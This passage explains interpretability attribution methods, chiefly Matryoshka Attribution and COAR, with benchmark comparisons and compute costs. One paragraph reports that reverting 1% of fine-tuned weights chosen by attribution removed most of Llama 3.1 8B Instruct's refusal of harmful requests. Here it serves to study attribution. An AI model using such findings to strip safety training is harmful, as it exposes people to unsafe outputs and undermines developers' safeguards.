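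The official benchmark tests connections and large components, so the paper added tests on individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Matryoshka Attribution had the highest CPR for every kind of unit, and its compactness was better or slightly worse than that of integrated gradients. Good results for neurons required tuning because the training algorithm, Adam, largely ignores the size of each gradient at its usual settings and follows only its sign. On four tasks with known key neurons, the learned ranking therefore scored worse than integrated gradients on compactness until the researchers changed a setting.

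The paper also applied the method to weights to find which changes during fine-tuning had taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests. It restored 1% of the weights to their earlier values and used unrelated abilities as a control. Choosing the weights with the learned ranking raised a score for compliance with harmful requests from 2.6 to 84.0 and lowered instruction-following accuracy from 74.7% to 71.7%. Choosing them with a version of integrated gradients that samples random points on the path raised compliance to only 59.5 and lowered accuracy to 47.5%. The learned ranking was therefore more effective and more specific in this test.

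### Regression on random ablations

Another alternative, COAR (component attribution via regression), uses no gradients. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) introduced it in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. For each example, COAR zeroes a random 5 or 10% of the components, records the margin between the right answer and the strongest wrong one, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. A linear regression then fits a score for each component so that the sum of the intact components' scores, plus a constant, predicts the margin.

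Shah and colleagues tested the scores on new random ablations. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual margins in three image classifiers. The components are filters in the first two and rows of weight matrices in the third.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal influence | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Conductance | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
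| Gradient times parameter | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Ablating one component at a time | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| COAR | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The comparison favours COAR, which learned from the same kind of ablation that the test uses. Conductance and internal influence are computed along a path between inputs and were not designed to predict the effect of zeroing weights. But ablating one component at a time uses the same intervention as the test, so its lower correlations again suggest that the effects of ablating components individually are a poor guide to the effect of ablating them together.

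COAR's scores also depend on the fraction of neurons ablated in each trial. In the earlier example of two neurons that can each replace the other, ablating one does damage only if the other is also ablated. Each of the two therefore gets a score of about 0.05 if each trial ablates 5% of the neurons, and about 0.5 if each trial ablates half.

Researchers can use COAR to look for specificity directly by comparing a component's scores on target examples with its scores on other examples. Shah and colleagues used this comparison to choose eight of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters, then zeroed them. Accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences fell from 66% to 20%, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

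The main obstacle for language models is the amount of computation required. COAR used 200,000 ablations per example for the vision transformer's 82,944 components, or about 2.4 per component. At the same rate, a language model with 229,376 neurons would need about 550,000 forward passes for one prompt, compared with ten backward passes for ten-step integrated gradients. In the neuron tests above, Matryoshka Attribution took 5,000 training steps per task, the same number of backward passes as ten-step integrated gradients on 500 examples. But Matryoshka Attribution produces one ranking for the whole task, while integrated gradients also gives separate scores for each prompt.

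### What a better benchmark score leaves open

A high CPR can mean that a circuit behaves very differently from the model. An average of 5.6 means that the circuits' logit differences, averaged over all sizes, were more than five times the full model's. *Matryoshka attribution* trained its scores to increase this difference, which favored dropping components that suppress the right answer. CMD is at least the distance between CPR and 1, so the same circuits would have an average CMD of at least 4.6, far worse than random selection's 0.74 on Llama. Training the scores to match the model closely might give a different ranking.

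The benchmark also tests sufficiency and not necessity, so a ranking can get a perfect curve even if it puts a backup neuron last.

High scores can also transfer between tasks. *Matryoshka attribution* learned rankings of whole heads and blocks in Llama for subtraction, addition and a task about months. Each ranking worked well on the other two tasks, and all three placed the same two attention heads near the top. This suggests a mechanism useful for several kinds of calculation rather than one specific to addition.

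Mueller and colleagues have a separate set of tests for descriptions of what a component computes, which none of these scores check. Researchers first propose that part of a model holds a particular variable, such as the carried digit in addition. They then take that part's activation from "30 + 47", which has no carry, and insert it while the model adds 17 and 25. If the part holds the carried digit, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. In Llama, the best result came from directions in the residual stream trained for this purpose, which gave the predicted answer only 65% of the time. Llama may not carry digits the way people do, or it may keep the carried digit somewhere else.
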